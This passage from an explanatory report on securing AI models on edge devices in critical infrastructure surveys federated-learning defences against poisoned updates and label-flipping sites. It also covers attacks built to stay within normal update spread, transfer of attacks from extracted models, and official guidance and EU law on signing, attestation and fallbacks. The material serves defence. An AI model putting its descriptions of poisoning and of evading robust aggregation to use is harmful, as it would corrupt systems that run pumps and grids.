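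Mixing gave much steadier results against real attacks. Allouah and colleagues trained on handwritten digits at 17 very different sites, 4 of them hostile, and tested four robust rules against five attacks. Each rule's worst accuracy across the attacks was 70 to 79% with mixing, 36 to 43% with bucketing and 10 to 58% with neither. Plain averaging reached 98% without attackers, so even the best defence lost about 19 points in its worst case.

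### Grouping similar sites and using trusted data

A server can do better if it has information besides the updates, such as its own small set of clean data. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026), the server computes a gradient on this trusted data and weights each site by how closely its gradient matches the direction of the server's. It ignores sites whose gradients point the opposite way.

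This can work even when most sites are hostile, which is impossible for a rule that uses only the updates. In one test, ten sites trained an image classifier and six of them used wrong labels. Plain averaging reached 27.6% accuracy and the new method reached 86.2%, compared with 91.0% without an attack. When the sites' data differed strongly, the new method's accuracy under attack fell to 74.2%. Even when the sites' data was similar, random updates from four of the ten sites cut accuracy to 62.0%, and a subtler attack by six sites, designed to stay within the normal spread of updates, cut it to 53.9%.

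The guarantee assumes that the trusted data resemble the honest sites' data, and any mismatch leaves a permanent error. If the server's data contain no sandy water, the sandy station's honest update may get a low score. Ruan and colleagues add that clean, trusted data are often unavailable. A utility that has them would still need examples from its unusual stations as well as its typical ones.

*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) addresses the mismatch by grouping similar sites and giving each group its own trusted data. An intermediate server checks each group, and a central server combines the results. On a standard image dataset, this improved accuracy under two strong attacks by more than 50% over FLTrust, which uses one central set of trusted data. But Rassou and Gonzalez had grouped the sites by each one's dominant kind of image. A real operator would have to find the groups, perhaps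 by pump type or water source.

The more realistic test used wildlife photographs from three African reserves. Under one of the strong attacks, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 43.0%, while the grouped method's fell only from 64.6% to 60.3%. Plain averaging was more accurate than both, with and without attacks. The result is tentative because training lasted only 200 rounds, but it suggests that a defence can reduce accuracy more than an attack does.

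Grouping also needs more data. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 trusted examples among ten groups instead of giving each group 100, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 96.3% to 78.8% without any attack. Small groups are also easier for an attacker to take over, because one hostile station makes up a third of a group of three but only a twelfth of a fleet of twelve.

### When the plain average wins

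Plain averaging is sometimes the better defence in theory as well. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who change labels but otherwise train honestly. Their updates can't be arbitrarily large, because they still come from real readings. When honest sites differ from one another about as much as they differ from the mislabelled sites, a robust aggregation rule discards useful updates to avoid a modest harm.

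In their experiments with ten sites, one of which had mislabelled data, plain averaging did best when each site held a single class of data. When the sites had similar data, robust aggregation rules usually did as well or better, and plain averaging was clearly the worst in a simple model of handwritten digits.

The choice of rule should therefore depend on what an attacker can reach. Averaging with a limit on each site's share may be best when the sites are very different, the training computers are well protected and the main worry is wrong labels. Averaging is unsafe if an intruder could edit updates directly. The result also doesn't cover false sensor readings with correct labels.

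The impossibility result assumes that the server has no information except the updates. A utility with twelve stations can call the one that sent 5.0 and ask about the water, or send an engineer to look at the pump. It could hold the unusual update until somebody has checked it, which would be impractical with a million phones. A hostile station would still go unnoticed if its updates stayed close to those of the other stations.

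### Variety as protection

Differences between devices can also protect a fleet, because a flaw in one product doesn't affect the others. Suppose a utility's twelve stations all use one vendor's gateway, and there is a 10% chance that attackers find a way into that product this year. The utility then has a 10% chance of losing all twelve. If it divides the stations equally among three vendors whose products have independent flaws, the chance of losing all twelve falls to 0.1%, but the chance that attackers get into at least one group of four rises to 27%. The expected number of stations lost is 1.2 either way.

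Variety therefore helps a utility that can run with eight stations but can't run if it loses them all. It hurts if the attacker needs only one foothold, as in federated learning, where four compromised stations would be a third of the participants. Variety may also raise the 10%, since the same staff have to maintain three products.

The solar cases show the benefit of a mixed fleet, since a break-in at one manufacturer's cloud doesn't reach the other manufacturers' inverters. By contrast, poor basic security at the camera company Verkada gave hackers access to 150,000 live customer cameras in 2021, according to Oesch and colleagues.

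The arithmetic assumes the flaws are independent, and often they aren't. Siemens' January flaw affected touchscreen panels, industrial PCs and network equipment because they all ran the same software. The Polish sites used several firmware versions, but the attackers got in through exposed remote-access devices and factory-set passwords.

The same question applies to AI models. If every device runs the same model, an attacker who extracts it from one captured device can craft inputs that fool all the others. Oesch and colleagues suggest giving devices different models, but warn that separately trained models often fall for the same inputs. They propose testing a fleet by building attacks from one or several captured models and trying them on devices the attacker hasn't captured. They expect the benefit of using different models to shrink as the attacker captures more devices, and it vanishes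 if the devices share passwords or software flaws. The operator would also have to train, test and update every model.

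## What official guidance and law ask of operators

No operator can put all of these defences in place at once, and security agencies have begun to publish lists of what to do. One of the most detailed for AI on edge computers is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's ITSP.80.101, which took effect on 15 July 2026. It contains ten controls, which the agency calls a practical baseline, and operators should add more where a failure would have severe consequences. The guidance is advisory, and operators face no penalty for ignoring it.

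### How the Canadian controls work

The operator first lists every edge system that uses any form of AI, including simple if-then rules and features that vendors have built into equipment. For each one, staff record what it does, what could happen if it fails, whether it affects physical equipment and whether they could take over by hand. They then sort the systems into three tiers (safety-critical, business-critical and operational) to decide what to protect first. A second list, called a bill of materials, covers each system's components, such as firmware, software libraries, models, datasets and configuration files. When researchers disclose a flaw, staff can use this list to check whether they own the affected version. Owners of devices built on Siemens' kit could not easily do this.

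Signing protects a model in transit from its maker to the device. The maker's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters a single byte, and signs it with a private key. Before loading a file, each gateway recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the matching public key it holds, and refuses the file if the check fails. Even very small chips can check a signature in a fraction of a second.

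The private key is harder to manage. If it is stored in the same cloud account that publishes new models, anyone who takes over the account can sign a malicious one. The agency wants operators to sign configuration files too, which would stop an intruder from quietly raising an alarm threshold. But an engineer who has to change a threshold at night then needs a way to get the change signed.

Each AI system should also have its own identity instead of relying on shared accounts and passwords written into firmware. Its credentials should be short-lived where possible and give access only to what the system needs. A stolen credential that expires after a day is much less useful to an attacker than the token that a Ray cluster's users share, which never expires.

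For sites that need more assurance, the agency suggests issuing credentials only after attestation. As the device starts, a protected chip records a hash of each piece of software before it runs. A server then sends a random number, and the chip signs the number and the hashes together. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old, clean report. If the hashes match the approved list, the server issues the credential.

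Short-lived credentials can cause trouble at remote sites. A pumping station that loses its mobile connection for two days cannot renew a one-day credential before it expires. The operator has to give such sites longer-lived credentials or make sure the pump runs without any.

Integrity monitoring continues the checks after loading. The device reports the hashes of its firmware and model, along with signs of the model's behaviour, such as the number of results and the model's confidence in them. A hash that changes without a planned update should trigger an alarm immediately. The behavioural signs are less reliable because the model's confidence also shifts when the weather or the water changes.

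The remaining controls matter most if the others fail. The operator separates the AI from the control network, allows only a few kinds of message between them and watches for unusual commands. Wherever AI affects physical equipment, staff work out the worst outcome and check that there is a safe fallback that does not rely on the AI. If there is none, they add one in hardware, such as an emergency stop or a valve that springs back to a safe position. Such a fallback is probably the most valuable control on the list, because it works whether the cause is an intruder, a poisoned model or an ordinary bug.

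### Four questions about a pump gateway

The agency suggests that operators start with one real device and answer four questions about it. For example, a wastewater station might have a gateway that reads the tank level, inflow and electricity price and advises staff on pump speed.

The gateway controls the pump every night if it applies its own advice whenever nobody answers within ten minutes, even though on paper a person sets the speed and it decides nothing by itself.

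*What inputs influence its decisions?* The obvious ones are the level, the inflow and the price. The speed limits in its configuration and every new version of the model also count. So does the archive of old readings that the model learned from, although the question's wording makes it easy to think only of live inputs.

*What happens if the device fails or an intruder controls it?* If it merely stops, staff lose its advice and keep the last speed. False advice is worse. Suppose the tank has a cross-section of 20 square metres, 360 cubic metres an hour flow in, and the gateway recommends a speed at which the pump removes only 300. The level rises by

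(360 − 300) / 20 = 3 metres an hour

With one metre to spare, the tank overflows after 20 minutes. An operator who checks the display every half hour could be too late, and if the intruder has also falsified the displayed level, checking would not help.

The fallback could be a float switch half a metre below the brim, wired directly to the pump's motor control. It would trip after ten minutes and run the pump at full speed. If the pump then removes 450 cubic metres an hour, the level falls by 4.5 metres an hour. This works only if the cable does not pass through the gateway, so someone has to trace the cable.

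The agency tells operators to use the answers to decide what to do first. Operators with weak inputs need better integrity checks and monitoring, while those facing severe consequences with a weak fallback need safety hardware, separation and human override. At this station, the float switch should come before the cryptography.

### What CISA and Microsoft add

In their December 2025 principles, CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, ask operators to consider first whether the plant needs AI or whether an established method would do. Where AI is justified, the agencies prefer designs that push data out of the OT network without leaving permanent inbound access. They want limits on AI that controls equipment without a person involved, and thresholds at which the plant reverts to conventional automation. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to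 make safety decisions".

They also give more advice on vendors than the Canadian agency does. A contract should cover whether the vendor may train on the operator's data and when the operator can switch AI features off. Buyers should ask whether the product works without constant access to the vendor's cloud.

But the principles do not call for signed models or attestation. This leaves a gap, because pushing data out does not cover how a retrained model gets back in, a step that the Canadian signing rules do cover.

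Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, published in September 2026, is mainly about who has to check that a system can be trusted. In the cloud, separate companies vouch for the hardware, the platform and the model weights, but at the edge, customers own much of this equipment and have to establish for themselves that they can trust it. Microsoft asks for both attestation for the device and provenance for the model (a record of where the model file came from and how its makers built it), because an approved device can still load a poisoned model, and a sound model can run on a hacked device.

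It also recommends a mediator, a separate program between the model and the equipment that uses fixed rules to allow or block each action the model proposes. For the pump, the mediator could reject any speed too low for the current inflow and any change after the fourth in an hour. It would still approve a bad speed if it relied on the same falsified inflow reading as the model, so Microsoft also asks for an independent approval, an interlock or fail-safe behaviour for actions with serious consequences.

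Much of Microsoft's advice concerns language models, AI agents and the theft of valuable weights, but a small pump model is hardly worth stealing. Microsoft also sells confidential computing, the hardware protection it describes, so it benefits if customers decide they need that protection.

| | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | CISA and ASD's ACSC | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed models | Yes, with a check before loading | Not requested | Yes, plus a record of how they were built |
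| Attestation | For higher-assurance sites | Not requested | Before releasing weights, keys or data |
| Access to training data | Datasets listed in the inventory | Control over who can view or change data | Evidence that a model's inputs are intact |
| Method for checking that training data are true | None | None | None |
| Fallback | Hardware independent of the AI | Return to conventional or manual control | Interlock or fail-safe for serious actions |
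| Lighter advice for small operators | For two of ten controls | None | None |

### Checking the training data

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security assumes that engineers usually train models centrally and then send them to the edge. Its ten controls mostly protect the finished model, and none mentions data poisoning. In an appendix, the Centre tells operators to treat data pipelines as critical software but does not explain how to check the data. A bill of materials can show which archive a model was trained on, but not whether the readings in it are true.

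CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to keep training data under their own control, decide who can change it, and protect it from deliberate and accidental poisoning. These are mostly access rules, and a hacked sensor can corrupt the data without breaking them because it has permission to write readings. The agencies also want staff to check the AI's output against other instruments or their own senses, which tests the model's answers more than the data behind them.

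Microsoft explains most clearly that a signature can prove where data came from without proving that the content is safe. Microsoft does not describe how an operator could establish that pump readings are safe.

The experiments on corrupted training suggest methods that the agencies could have listed, such as checking readings against the physics of the tank, counting the records of each fault and keeping an offline copy. CISA and its partners do recommend passing data through an audited staging area between the plant and the business network, which would be a suitable place for such checks. Software could hold new readings there until they passed.

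The agencies can reasonably justify putting this late because the known attacks on plants exploited weaknesses such as factory-set passwords, not training data. But an operator who fully follows all three documents could still train a model on false readings.

### Data poisoning in the EU AI Act

EU law requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to the manipulation of training data (data poisoning) and of pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning).

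This definition of model poisoning is narrower than the one researchers use, since a false update from a hostile site in federated learning is not obviously a pre-trained component. The article's general duty to resist outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses would probably cover such an update. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A utility that trains a model for its own use can therefore be a provider.

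Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify how much false data a system must withstand or how to test it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies several legal shortcomings in the provisions. Technical standards should supply the missing detail, but they are late, and lawmakers gave the delay as one reason for changing the Act in 2026.

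The change came through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. It moved the start date for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure by 16 months. The main dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
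| Cyber Resilience Act: remaining duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in products under other EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act: older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Lawmakers removed AI in machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk rules, and the Commission can instead set AI requirements under machinery law, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

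Unless it is intended for public authorities, a system already in use before December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. A private water company that installed a model in November 2027 could run it for years without Article 15 applying. Retraining the model on new readings probably would not count as a design change.

Many infrastructure models will not qualify as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) sets out the three conditions in the Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for consultation until 23 June 2026. The system must be a safety component, it must help to run one of the listed services (electricity, gas, heating and water supply, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure), and the operator using it must have official status as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

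In the draft, an AI pressure sensor for a water network is high-risk, but a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is not, as long as independent safety systems keep working. In the European Commission's examples, software that spots anomalies is high-risk if it supports decisions on grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it spots anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check.

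Tools used only for cybersecurity are also outside the rules, so Article 15 would not cover Gupta and Yao's detector or the others that watch network traffic for intruders. This is a serious gap, because a saboteur has more reason to corrupt an intrusion detector than a maintenance model.

Whether the amended Act's rules cover the pump gateway depends on its fallback. Under the Act, AI used only to optimise performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The rules therefore probably do not cover the gateway if it has a working float switch as a fallback. Without that switch, bad advice could flood the station with sewage, and the rules might apply if the operator is a critical entity.

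Operators therefore have a good incentive to build independent fallbacks. But once they do, Article 15 no longer requires anyone to protect the model's training data, and a poisoned model could still waste electricity or wear out the pump.

### Duties on the makers of connected products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to the makers of most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, which should include edge gateways and the dongles on solar inverters. Makers now have 24 hours to send an early warning after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). A fuller report is due within 72 hours, and a final one within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reporting rules also cover products already on the market.

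From 11 December 2027, makers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws. They must ship products with secure default settings, track the software components inside them, and provide free security updates for at least five years in most cases. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The rule on default settings should make new equipment harder to break into than the devices in Poland that had factory-set passwords. The support period is short for industrial equipment. A gateway bought in January 2028 might stop receiving updates in 2033, but plants often run such equipment for twenty years.

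Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, a high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This spares makers from proving the same thing twice, but it could weaken protection against poisoning if assessors concentrate on software flaws, which they know best. The condition that the maker's declaration must show the level of protection Article 15 requires should help prevent this.

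Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act, a larger share than a year earlier. Greenbone sells security software and gains from alarm about the deadline, but it did not conduct the survey.

### Can a small utility do all this?

A water company with six employees cannot run a round-the-clock monitoring centre or its own signing system. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, found that operators' differing resources strongly affect how well they can manage AI risks. It calls for programmes to give poorer operators money, training data and skilled staff. CyberScoop reports that many power and water operators are losing experienced workers to retirement, which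 may be making the staff shortage worse.

None of the three documents estimates what its controls would cost. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security offers small organisations simpler steps only for detecting attacks and monitoring, not for the inventory, signing, machine identities or fail-safes.

Some of the agency's simpler steps also suit an office better than a pumping station. It suggests using the antivirus software built into a company's computers, which may not run on a vendor's gateway. It also suggests automatically quarantining a device after a warning sign such as a spike in processor use, but retraining a model on the device could cause such a spike. If the gateway also carries the station's alarms, quarantining it would block them.

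The objection is strongest for the cryptographic controls. A utility with 30 gateways whose credentials last one day would need 10,950 renewals a year, which is too many to do by hand but easy for a vendor's automated service. A small utility should therefore make signed updates and automatic renewal a condition of purchase. The Cyber Resilience Act will strengthen the utility's position when it asks vendors for updates and secure defaults.

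The objection is much weaker for the inventory and the fail-safes. If the four questions take two hours per gateway, 30 gateways take 60 hours, about a week and a half of one person's time. The staff who know the pumps are the right people to answer the questions, and an electrician can install a float switch without a security specialist.

A company this size will still find it hard to judge whether training data are true. It could ask its vendor how the vendor checks them, or share the work with neighbouring utilities. It could also do without the model. The Canadian agency, CISA and ASD's ACSC all advise against adding AI where the benefit is too small to justify the extra complexity, and a station with two pumps and a steady inflow may not need it.
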